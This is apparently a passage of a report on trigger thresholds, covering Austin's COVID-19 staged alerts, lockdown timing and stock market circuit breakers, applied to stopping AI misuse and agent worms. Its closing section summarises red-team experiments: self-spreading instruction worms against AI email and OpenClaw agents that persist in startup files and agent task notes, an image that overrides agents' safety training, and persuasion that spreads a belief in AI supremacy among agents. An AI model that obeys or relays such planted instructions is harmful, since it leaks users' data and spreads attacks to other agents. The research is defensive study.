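Confirmed cases were the most widely published figure, but they rose and fell with the supply of tests as well as with the virus. Slow laboratories and old computer systems also made the counts less reliable. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health moves away from COVID hospital admissions as key indicator* reports that in August 2020, after a fault in the state's system, Austin's health department received 2,200 cases at once, some from as far back as April. A trigger based on reported cases could have fired that day without any rise in infections.

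Deaths are harder to miss, but they came three weeks after infection on average and were reported later still. The number of patients in hospital depends on how long they stay, which changes with the age of the people falling ill. Yang and colleagues concluded that new hospital admissions gave the clearest early signal. The reporting fraction for admissions probably varied less than that for cases, because seriously ill people usually go to hospital even when tests are scarce. Most public dashboards didn't include admissions, so Austin had to collect the data from its hospitals.

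The city used a seven-day average. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, explain that this smooths out chance variation and removes the weekly rhythm in hospital reporting. However, the average lags admissions by about three days. It is about 8% below the current level if admissions double every 25 days, and 31% below if they double every five days.

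### From hospital beds to a threshold

Duque and colleagues simulated epidemics in which people move from susceptible to infected, then to infectious, and from there to recovery, hospital or death. Each step takes time, so people infected before a lockdown can still fall ill and reach hospital after it begins, and a safe threshold must leave enough beds for them. The researchers tested possible thresholds on 300 simulated epidemics. They chose the threshold with the fewest expected days of lockdown among those with at most a 1% chance of exceeding hospital capacity.

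This first version had only two settings. Lockdown cut transmission by 90% from its level before the pandemic, and the relaxed setting cut it by 40%. With about 3,240 beds available, the best rule was to lock down at 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and at 215 a day after that, when growing immunity would limit the next wave. The city would lift the lockdown once admissions fell below the trigger and COVID-19 patients occupied less than 60% of the beds.

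The rule required an average of 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021, compared with 555 days for a permanent lockdown. With no further lockdown, demand would have exceeded capacity by 80%. A cautious official might have picked a round number such as 50 admissions as the trigger, which would also have protected the hospitals but added more than 150 days of lockdown.

The researchers warned that their rule limited hospital crowding but not deaths. They projected about 2,900 deaths under it, compared with 81 under permanent lockdown. The result depended on shielding people at high risk. If shielding cut their risk by 80% instead of 95%, the thresholds would have to fall to 30 and 110, lockdown would last about 350 days, and deaths would more than double.

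Yang and colleagues extended the method to four stages and changed its constraint. Hospitals in the area had estimated they could take 1,500 COVID-19 patients, 331 of them in intensive care. About 30% of patients needed intensive care, so those beds would run out first. The researchers assigned a cost to each day of restrictions, ten times higher at each stricter stage, and required that 95% of simulated epidemics stay within intensive-care capacity. This produced thresholds of 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

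They then ran other rules through the same simulation, from October 2020 to September 2021:

| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, set to protect intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, set to protect intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect hospital beds overall | 0 | 20% |
| France's rule, based on intensive-care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
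| A Harvard institute's rule, based on reported cases | 42 | 0% |

The French rule led to more lockdown than the best rule and still failed more often, because by the time intensive-care beds fill up, many more patients will soon need them. The rule that protected hospital beds overall used a good indicator but the wrong capacity limit. An AI deployer could make the same mistake by planning around server capacity when the staff who review abuse reports will run out of time first. The comparison favours the researchers' own rule, since they optimised it on the same model they used to test all five.

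The intermediate stages only slowed the spread. Yang and colleagues estimated that, in a population without immunity, the reproduction number would be 2.29 in the mildest stage, 1.87 and 1.45 in the next two, and 1.02 in the strictest. Even in the strictest stage, therefore, cases would fall only if some people were immune. The milder stages gained time and made the strictest one less likely to be needed.

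### What each stage asked of residents

The City of Austin published its five-stage chart, *COVID-19* (2020), on 13 May 2020. FOX 7 Austin's *Mayor Adler, local leaders announce guidelines to reopen economy amid COVID-19* lists the original thresholds. *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) gives the later thresholds, and the city's revised chart, *COVID-19* (2021), gives the business limits.

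| Stage | Daily admissions, May 2020 | Daily admissions, November 2021 | Recommended business capacity, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | under 5 | 100% |
| 2 | under 5 | 5 to under 15 | 75% |
| 3 | 5–19 | 15 to under 30 | 50–75% |
| 4 | 20–69 | 30 to under 50 | 25–50% |
| 5 | 70 or more | 50 or more | contactless service only |

The chart also listed separate advice for people at higher and lower risk of severe illness. In Stage 3, for example, the city told higher-risk residents to avoid non-essential travel, dining and shopping, and told everyone to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. In Stage 5, it asked all residents to avoid gatherings outside their household and to dine out or shop only when essential.

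The system had an indicator, thresholds and actions, but the actions were recommendations, so crossing a threshold did not oblige anyone to take them. Mark Escott, the interim health authority, told the television station KVUE that the chart was "not designed to be a policy document". The legal news site JD Supra notes that a change of stage had no effect on local health ordinances, which officials issued separately.

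### The winter of 2020–21

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and found that the two strictest stages had to begin earlier. City leaders feared that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they waited to announce it until admissions began to rise. Shortly before Thanksgiving they lowered the Stage 5 threshold to 50.

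Admissions averaged 30 a day at the start of December and passed 50 on 21 December, reaching 50.1, according to the television station KHOU. Escott said that officials would watch the trend for a few days, and the city declared Stage 5 on 23 December, when the average was 54.4 (Community Impact, 2020). Admissions were doubling about every 25 days, and at that rate a two-day wait lets them grow by only 5% or 6%.

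The number of patients in intensive care kept rising for three weeks after admissions crossed the threshold and peaked on 12 January 2021, just below the limit of 200. At December's rate of growth, admissions would have taken about 12 more days to reach the old threshold of 70. Without the October revision, the hospitals would therefore probably have run out of intensive-care beds.

Yang and colleagues report that by 22 March 2021 Travis County, which includes Austin, had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole, 120 for Houston's county and 143 for Dallas's. Among the state's 22 hospital regions, the Austin area also spent the fewest days that winter under state-ordered limits on businesses and elective surgery. How much the alerts contributed is hard to say, because the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between counties in age, wealth and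 the share of residents who can work from home. Escott and Austin's mayor, Steve Adler, who co-wrote the paper, were also assessing a system they had run.

### Thresholds that officials changed or ignored

Officials sometimes kept a stage in force after admissions had fallen far enough to relax it. In August 2020, admissions averaged 29 a day, below the Stage 4 threshold of 40, but the city stayed in Stage 4. Escott wanted to wait until fewer than 5% of tests were positive, partly because some students would return to school in September. In October 2021, Community Impact (2021) reported an average of 14.1, just below the Stage 2 threshold of 15, and noted that the health department usually waited for a persistent trend before changing stages.

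They were also sometimes slow to tighten. During the Delta wave of summer 2021, average admissions rose from 9 on 4 July to 67 on 4 August, according to the City of Austin, which means they doubled about every 11 days. CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19* reports that the Stage 5 threshold was now a range from 50 to 90, depending on the rate of increase. A range fits the logic of the threshold formula, but it also gives officials room to delay. The average had been above 50 for several days before they declared Stage 5.

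Delay mattered more with the Omicron variant. Austin Chronicle's *Austin Returns to Stage 4 of COVID Risk Guidelines* (2021) reports that the city lowered the Stage 4 threshold from 29 to 24 in late December 2021. Average admissions were already at 36 on 28 December and passed 50 on 31 December. By the time the city announced Stage 5 in early January, they were above 70, according to the newsletter ATXtoday. Admissions had risen about 40% during a wait of less than a week, whereas they had barely risen during the two-day wait a year earlier.

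The rule for standing down caused a different problem. In *Projections for Variants of Concern under Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System* (October 2021), Arslan, Morton and colleagues tested the existing thresholds against the Delta variant. Admissions fell far enough for a return to Stage 1 in only 11 of 300 simulations (3.67%). In all 11, relaxing led to a rapid surge that could threaten intensive care. The researchers suggested lowering the Stage 1 threshold from five admissions a day to zero.

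A month later they repeated the analysis with updated assumptions. In 21% of simulations the city returned to Stage 1 before the end of the year, and a surge again followed every time. This time they proposed a second condition for relaxing restrictions. The city would move to Stage 1 only if there had also been fewer than five reported cases per 100,000 people over the past week, and to Stage 2 only if there had been fewer than ten. Case counts had been too unreliable to use for deciding when to start restrictions, but the researchers noted that a larger share of infections seemed to be reported after a surge. Using both indicators prevented the surges in their Delta simulations, but only delayed and softened the next wave when they simulated a variant 2.5 times as transmissible as those before Delta.

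Austin added the case rates to its chart that November. In March 2022 it replaced the stages with the CDC's three community levels (Bencivengo, 2022, *Austin Public Health Introduces New Risk-Based Guidelines to Align with CDC Recommendations*).

### The cost of acting one or two weeks late

In a May 2020 preprint, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated how many COVID-19 infections and deaths the United States would have prevented by acting earlier. They fitted a model of transmission in 3,142 counties to reported infections and deaths, using commuting and travel data to represent movement between counties. They then reran the model with the same fall in transmission one or two weeks earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) reports their estimate that acting one week earlier would have prevented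 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both.

The share of infections prevented by acting a week earlier depends on the doubling time. Preventing 57% implies that infections grew 2.3-fold in that week, doubling about every six days. Pei and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier in the New York area would have prevented 83% of cases, which implies a doubling time of less than three days.

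Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint, notes that the model treats all measures as a single package, so it can't show which of them mattered, and that the results apply mainly to densely populated cities. Pei and colleagues also assumed that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died. They acknowledge that uncertainty, economic concerns and slow administration make early action harder in practice.

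Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method for England, measuring how fast confirmed cases grew each day instead of modelling transmission. Cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day at first, by 1.06 after the government advised social distancing on 17 March 2020, and by 0.96 under the lockdown that began on 24 March. The lockdown's effect took 10 to 14 days to appear in the data. They then moved both changes earlier and simulated the epidemic 100,000 times.

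In the simulation, locking down one week earlier would have meant 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. Locking down two weeks earlier would have meant 93% fewer cases. Simple exponential growth gives the same percentages for cases. At 21% a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week, so starting a week earlier divides them by 3.8, a 74% reduction. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the simulation also assumes exponential growth. The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for cases because it assumes that the same share of patients would have died in less crowded hospitals, and because many deaths occurred in care homes, where a lockdown of the general population had less effect.

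Earlier action would also have made the lockdown shorter. Bringing new cases down to their 1 June level took 69 days of lockdown, but it would have taken 35 if the measures had started a week earlier. Cases grew by 21% a day before the measures and fell by only about 4% a day during lockdown, so each week of unchecked growth took almost five weeks to reverse. An official who delays to spare the economy may therefore cause a longer shutdown.

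Some evidence points to a smaller effect. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compares regions and finds that the timing of an order, treated as a continuous variable, shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about one day. However, the regions that acted latest did show a strong effect, and the date of a peak is a poor measure of its height. Austin's own model, reported in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, showed the risk of delay more clearly in March 2020. It projected that a two-week delay would bring the peak in demand four weeks closer and cause a shortage of intensive-care beds. That analysis informed the city's stay-home order of 24 March.

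### Earlier signals than admissions

Infected people shed the virus into sewage whether or not they take a test, so wastewater can show infections that case counts miss. *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) combines measurements from 48 Austrian treatment plants into a national curve and builds an automatic alert on it. *Defining the lead time of wastewater-based epidemiology for COVID-19* (2021) cites the University of Arizona's claim to have caught a dormitory outbreak before it started. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* (2024) cites a study that found wastewater gave five weeks' warning of COVID-19 peaks in Detroit before the Omicron wave.

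When a dormitory's wastewater tests positive, officials can respond by testing everyone who lives there. A city-wide concentration is harder to act on because rain dilutes the virus, people shed different amounts of it, and officials have to work out how many hospital patients to expect at a given level. Symptom surveys can also show a rise before admissions do, but they can't easily distinguish COVID-19 from influenza or a cold.

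Austin's case rate gave useful warning of Omicron. On 29 December 2021, when admissions were only at the Stage 4 level, the city had 405 reported cases per 100,000 people over the past week, four times the Stage 5 threshold of 100. CultureMap Austin (2022) reported that the rate had reached 1,066.8 by 5 January. If it had grown at the same pace before 29 December, it would have passed 100 around 19 December, about 12 days before admissions passed 50.

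The right case threshold depends on how severe the variant is. Arslan and colleagues estimated that symptomatic patients were 80% more likely to be hospitalized with Delta than with earlier variants. A threshold set before Delta would therefore have been too high during the Delta wave, and would be too low for a less severe variant. An admissions threshold needs less adjustment because admissions directly measure demand for hospital beds.

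International alerts had a mixed record. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* compares the World Health Organization's weekly country alerts with hospital data from a group of countries. In most cases the alert came before hospital numbers peaked. But the system added Luxembourg to its watchlist only when hospital numbers there had almost peaked, and it lowered its alert levels for Cyprus and Finland while theirs were still rising. Warning before the peak is also an easy test to pass, because the best time to act is many doublings earlier.

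Health agencies also tried to track the reproduction number, but hospital admissions reflect infections from days or weeks earlier. In one of the simulations by Pei and colleagues, restrictions ended on 4 May 2020 and the reproduction number rose to 1.5 in every county. Confirmed cases still kept falling for almost two weeks, so an official who relied on those counts would have thought reopening was safe.

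Meyers's group tried to close this gap with mobile-phone data on people's movements, which arrive sooner than hospital records. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* estimates that Austin's reproduction number fell to 0.91 on 6 April 2020, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.3, so the epidemic could have been shrinking quickly or growing. By 6 June, a few weeks after Texas began to reopen, the estimate was 1.7 with a range from 1.3 to 2.0, clear evidence of growth. The city ordered masks and limited gatherings nine days later.

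### Critical slowing down

Critical slowing down offers the possibility of a warning before growth begins. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, and for an infectious disease the tipping point is a reproduction number of 1. Suppose travellers bring 100 extra cases into a city where the reproduction number R is below 1. After n generations of infection, the number of new cases descended from them is

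100 × Rⁿ

If R is 0.5, this number halves in one generation. If R is 0.9, halving takes between six and seven generations, and if R is 0.99, it takes 69. As R approaches 1, the effects of each shock last longer and overlap with those of the next. Case counts then resemble those of the previous days more closely (higher autocorrelation) and swing more widely (higher variance). An analyst can watch for both changes without knowing why transmission is rising.

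The method works best when R rises slowly, for example as immunity fades over many months, and is unlikely to work when R jumps. In Austin the estimate was close to 1 throughout April 2020 and rose well above it within weeks of reopening, so there was no slow rise to observe. A much more transmissible variant can also make R jump. The method cannot warn of a new computer worm, because the worm's reproduction number is above 1 from the moment of release.

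After a large wave, cases may still be falling when R starts to rise again, and the falling numbers reduce the variance just when the theory predicts an increase. Smoothing, by contrast, creates false warning signs, because two successive seven-day averages share six of their seven days and so resemble each other however fast the system recovers. Rising variance may justify collecting better data, but it is weak grounds for closing businesses.

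### When people act first and politicians intervene

People change their behaviour without waiting for an official threshold. In England, most of the slowdown in the virus's spread came before the legal lockdown could have had much effect. Growth rates measured by Arnold and colleagues imply that, after the government's advice of 17 March, the doubling time rose from about 3.6 days to 12. Some people may have become cautious simply because they saw others falling ill. Critics can therefore argue that the modelled effects of formal measures include changes that would have happened anyway, and that thresholds calculated from such models are unreliable.

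Frequent recalculation partly corrects for changes in behavior. Meyers's group compared its assumptions with new hospital data every week, and admissions reflect how people are behaving. If residents become cautious early, admissions grow more slowly and the trigger fires later or not at all, which does little harm. Austin encouraged early caution by showing admissions and thresholds on a public dashboard. Fatigue is more dangerous. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if people ignore a stage that is supposed to cut transmission by 70%, hospitals can fill up even though officials followed the rule exactly.

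Political intervention is harder to build into a model. Duque and colleagues wrote that triggers should "guide rather than dictate policy", and gave the example of an outbreak in a single nursing home that pushes admissions over the threshold without a wider rise. Such judgement can prevent false alarms, but the Texas government's intervention at the end of 2020 had nothing to do with the indicator. On 29 December, with Austin in Stage 5, Adler and the county judge, Andy Brown, restricted restaurant dining over the New Year. Governor Greg Abbott told restaurants to stay open (Texas Tribune, *Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton tell Austin restaurants to defy COVID-19 order*, 2020). Two lower courts sided with the city, but the state's supreme court blocked the restrictions on 1 January (Texas Tribune, 2021).

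Yang and colleagues had tried to avoid such a conflict by building the system around keeping hospitals from overflowing and keeping restrictions short, two goals they expected every level of government to accept. Agreeing on these goals didn't settle who had the power to close a restaurant. The city could change its advice whenever it chose, but its binding order lasted only three days.

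## Automatic trading halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges leave much less room for judgement than Austin did, where officials could delay a stage and the state could overrule them. Their market-wide circuit breakers halt trading once prices have fallen by a published percentage, and nobody has to approve the halt. Falling prices can also cause further falls, because investors who see others selling have a reason to sell first. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a bank run and call circuit breakers the standard tool against it. Several decades of use show how people behave when they know exactly where a trigger is.

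### The American rule

The American rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares, has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 pm, which lets the market close normally at 4 pm.

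The rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% and trading became disorderly. The presidential commission that investigated the crash argued that exchanges should plan coordinated halts in advance, because otherwise they would depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and their industry advisers, quotes this passage.

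The first thresholds, adopted in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, equal to 12% and 19% at the time. Share prices then rose so much that by July 1996 the same falls amounted to only 4.5% and 7%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, a fall of 4.54% triggered the first halt, though the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, and within 24 minutes the Dow had lost another 200 points and triggered the second halt, which closed the market for the day.

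The exchanges switched from points to percentages in 1998 and set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The present levels followed in 2012. Like the old point thresholds, a fixed threshold of 500 abuse reports a day would become too easy to reach as an AI provider's service grew, because the number of routine reports would grow too. The provider could regularly recalculate the threshold from the number of users or requests.

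### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold fired for the first time in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and then three more times within ten days. The MWCB Working Group recorded how each day went:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

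On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened. In each of the four halts, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Index futures, which are contracts on the future value of the index, trade on a separate exchange in Chicago. Its staff heard each halt announced on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after stock trading stopped. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during the four delays. The delays would have been longer if the New York Stock Exchange had not opened the call each day before the index had fallen 7%.

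The mechanism clearly worked, but its effect on the market is harder to establish. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed prices, because quotes fluctuated less after trading resumed. The SEC found this evidence inconclusive because prices normally fluctuate most at the start of the day and then settle, and three of the halts came too early to compare trading before and after. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares prices during the halts with a control group and finds that volatility rose immediately after reopening, but that the halts also brought buyers back to the shares that had fallen furthest.

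### Four days in China

China's regulator announced its own circuit breaker in December 2015, after the CSI 300 index of large companies lost 45% in three months that summer. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in either direction would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes what followed. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 pm, and trading halted for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7%, which closed the market at 1:33 pm. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 am and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. Investors could trade for only 13 minutes that day, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit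 Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

A spokesman for the regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout*, a news report from that day, adds that analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

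With China's thresholds, the US market would have closed early on all four days in March 2020 when trading halted, once within a second of opening, even if nobody had traded differently. If the US had kept its first threshold at 7% but closed the market at a second threshold of 9%, it would have closed early on three of those days. The actual second threshold was 13%, six points beyond the first, and the market never reached it.

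### Why a halt can attract prices

The magnet effect is the tendency of traders to sell sooner when they expect a halt, which makes the halt more likely. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. A trader who has to sell a large holding normally spreads the sales over time to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt seems close, the trader sells everything at once rather than risk being unable to finish.

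*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that prices can behave this way even when nobody urgently needs to sell. In the paper's model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares, which is safe only while they can sell some if the price falls. A closed market would leave them with both the shares and the debt, so they sell shares and repay their loans as the price nears the threshold. The buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth. At the threshold, the price reflects the pessimists' view alone, however little of the market's wealth they hold.

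Nearing the threshold thus pushes the price down and makes it more volatile, so the price is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a circuit breaker. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a closure would last longer. The two Chinese closures fit this prediction, since prices fell from the first threshold to the second much faster on Thursday morning than on Monday afternoon. However, the faster fall on Thursday may also have occurred because traders had seen what happened on Monday.

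Chen and colleagues warn anyone who sets a threshold from past data that records from before the rule existed will understate how often it will be triggered, because nobody was reacting to it then. The threshold formula for AI incidents has the same weakness, because it assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose a provider announces the number of abuse reports at which it will switch off an image tool. Users who want to misuse the tool may rush to do so before it is switched off. If the rush cuts the doubling time from six hours to three, cases will multiply by 256 instead of 16 during a 24-hour reaction time.

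### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* summarises a test of the model by its developers and Hao Xing, who used data from 2013 to 2020 on futures that track the S&P 500. As the index came closer to a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The rise in volatility also accelerated near the threshold, as the model predicts. However, an index close to the threshold has already fallen a long way, usually on alarming news, and markets are volatile on such days with or without a circuit breaker.

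Jian and colleagues dealt with this problem by including a control period without the rule, in which the Chinese index also moved enough to have triggered a halt. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold while the rule was in force, but not during the control period. Demand to trade rose before a halt while the supply of offers stayed flat, which is consistent with a rush to sell. However, they found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the general tendency of prices to fall, and the rule was in force for only four days.

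The American halts of March 2020, by contrast, provide evidence against a magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' industry association, finds that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect, noting that the index kept falling after the 7% halts and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. The Working Group's argument is weak, because the theory predicts that prices will approach the threshold faster, not that they will stop there. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to anticipate them.

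The findings are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on how long a halt lasts. The 2017 model assumes that trading stops for the rest of the day, as it did in China's second stage, whereas American traders faced a 15-minute pause at 7%. The American rule also closes the market for the day if the index falls 20%, but it has not fallen nearly that far in a day since the rule took its present form, so nobody knows how traders would behave near that threshold.

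Circuit breakers are not necessarily harmful, even if the magnet effect is strong. In the model, a circuit breaker makes very large price swings within a day less likely but medium-sized ones more likely. In the published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker may leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much they trade to share risk and how much they speculate irrationally.

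### Spacing, pauses and restarts

In the failures of 1997 and 2016, the second stage was triggered before the first had much chance to work. For a harm that grows exponentially, a planner can calculate the minimum gap between the two thresholds. If cases double once before a throttle takes effect, the threshold for a full shutdown should be more than twice the threshold for the throttle. Otherwise, triggering the throttle will always lead to a shutdown.

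A mild first stage can also fire too often. South Korea's exchange uses "sidecars", which briefly restrict computer-driven trading, before its full circuit breaker. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that sidecars had fired 43 times that year on the main KOSPI market by 30 July, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis, and that prices often kept falling until the full halt. The full halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026), so most sidecars were not followed by one. These counts don't show how many falls the sidecars prevented.

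Korea's full circuit breaker triggers only if the index stays at least 8% down for more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). This guards against a momentary error in the data. For a harm that doubles every six hours, waiting ten minutes for confirmation would add only about 2% to the number of cases.

The original American trading halt was set at one hour. The exchanges cut this to 30 minutes in 1996 because their systems had become better at handling large order imbalances, and it is now 15 minutes. In practice, trading stops for somewhat longer because each share reopens through an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. In March 2020, all S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

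If the reopening time is fixed, traders know how long they will be unable to sell, which should weaken the magnet effect. A fixed time also limits the harm from a false alarm. An AI provider could put a similar timer on a throttle triggered by weak evidence, so that it expires after an hour unless a person confirms the incident. Full containment should not end on a timer. A market pause works because traders use it to gather information and may change their minds, but a worm would resume spreading once containment ended.

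Exchanges also test their procedures, and while preparing a test in 2019 they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day closure. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. Under rules the SEC approved in 2022, they must report on every halt within six months and review any fall of more than 5%, even if it causes no halt. By reviewing near misses in this way, an AI provider would learn whether its threshold is too high before a serious incident occurs.

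### Whether to publish the threshold

Public thresholds let brokers prepare and make it hard for an exchange to favour anyone, but they also let traders anticipate a halt and rush to trade before it. Winkelmann (2025) describes this as a trade-off between simple, transparent rules and the bad incentives they create. An indicator that is harder to anticipate than a price level might weaken those incentives. The economist Hui Chen, who helped develop the model with optimists and pessimists, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on the price level alone. Chen saw no obvious sign of disorderly trading in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts.

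Austin published its thresholds because residents who became cautious early slowed the virus, whereas traders who sell before an expected halt make prices fall faster. Whether an AI provider should publish its thresholds therefore depends on who is likely to react. If an agent worm approached a published threshold, companies that run AI agents might disconnect vulnerable ones, which would help contain it. People who misuse an image tool would be more likely to rush to use it before the provider acted. For viral misuse, the provider could publish the indicator and the planned action but give the exact threshold only to its regulator, who could then check whether the provider had acted on time.

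### Where the comparison with AI incidents fails

Exchanges get a new, almost exact reading of the S&P 500 every second, while an AI provider sees only a fraction of cases and has to estimate the rest. Exchanges can also undo some of the effects of a late halt. In March 2020 they cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the halts had begun, but nobody can undo the theft of a password or recall an abusive image that others have copied.

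Proposals for "circuit breakers" on AI systems take their name from trading halts, which work because shares trade on a limited number of exchanges that all follow the same rule and can be stopped with one message. The most similar AI incident is viral misuse of a single company's service, since the company can switch the service off. An agent worm would be harder to stop because it may be running on thousands of machines with different owners, some of them using copies of a model that no provider controls. Even in March 2020, with every exchange on the same call, index futures traded for a minute after shares had stopped. Most owners of infected machines would not be on any such call and would have no duty to stop.

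## Laboratory experiments with worms that use AI

How hard an agent worm is to stop depends largely on where its AI model runs. Instruction worms consist only of text that passes from one agent to the next and relies on whatever model each agent already uses, often one that a company hosts. Self-hosting worms are software that breaks into machines and runs its own copy of a model on them. Researchers have built both kinds in isolated test networks. Their experiments give early estimates of how fast such worms spread, but conditions in most of them favoured the worm.

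### Worms made of instructions

Morris II, a worm from a 2024 experiment, spread through AI email assistants. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how each assistant that processed an infected email leaked data and forwarded the worm's instructions to the next. In another early experiment, Agent Smith, researchers planted a manipulated image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs, and the image overrode the safety training of almost all of them. If each agent has one chat per round, the number of affected agents can at most double every round, so reaching a million agents takes at least 20 rounds.

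*AgentWorm*, first released as *ClawWorm*, moved from testing simplified agents to testing software that people use. The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations, and connected them through simulated chat channels. An infected agent stores the worm's instructions in a file that it reads each time it starts, carries them out, and passes them to other agents it meets. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps worked.

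The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five AI models. The rate was lowest for Kimi-K2.5, at 40%, and highest for MiniMax-M2.5, at 84%. Infected add-ons from OpenClaw's marketplace succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for plain messages and 51% for web pages. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the worm succeeded at the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. A permanent limit on how often one agent may repeat a request to another would remove some of the advantage of repeated attempts, without anyone having to detect an outbreak.

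In a sample exchange, an agent passed the instructions to a newcomer less than two minutes after receiving them. In all 90 persistence tests, the instructions were still in the startup file after five restarts. But instructions sent as plain messages became less effective as they spread, because each model reworded them and made them vaguer. They passed through an average of 3.0 agents out of a possible five, while infected add-ons, which agents forward unchanged, averaged 4.8.

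Other experiments show that instruction worms can spread without a shared platform or direct messages. In Zha and Wang (2026), *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a worm made three hops between different agent programs with no human action after its release. It used the notes that agents keep about pending tasks and reread on a schedule. Stored instructions can therefore take effect hours after they arrive, and deleting the original message doesn't remove them. A count of agents visibly spreading the worm would lag behind the number infected.

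*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants that never contact each other and only read and write files for their users. The attack still reached 60–80% of them in the larger simulations, in chains of up to eight hops. Its speed depends on how often people exchange files, so it should spread more slowly than a worm that agents send themselves. In the main experiments, each assistant sent its files through an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the worm's instructions to full strength. Strict limits on outgoing connections would disable that version. Without the service, the worm deteriorated with every hop.

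In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL studied ideas that spread by persuasion. They simulated a team of six coding agents that could message each other. One agent started with a belief and the aim of spreading it. In one run, the belief was a harmless love of whales, and the other agents began a project to preserve whale sounds. A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

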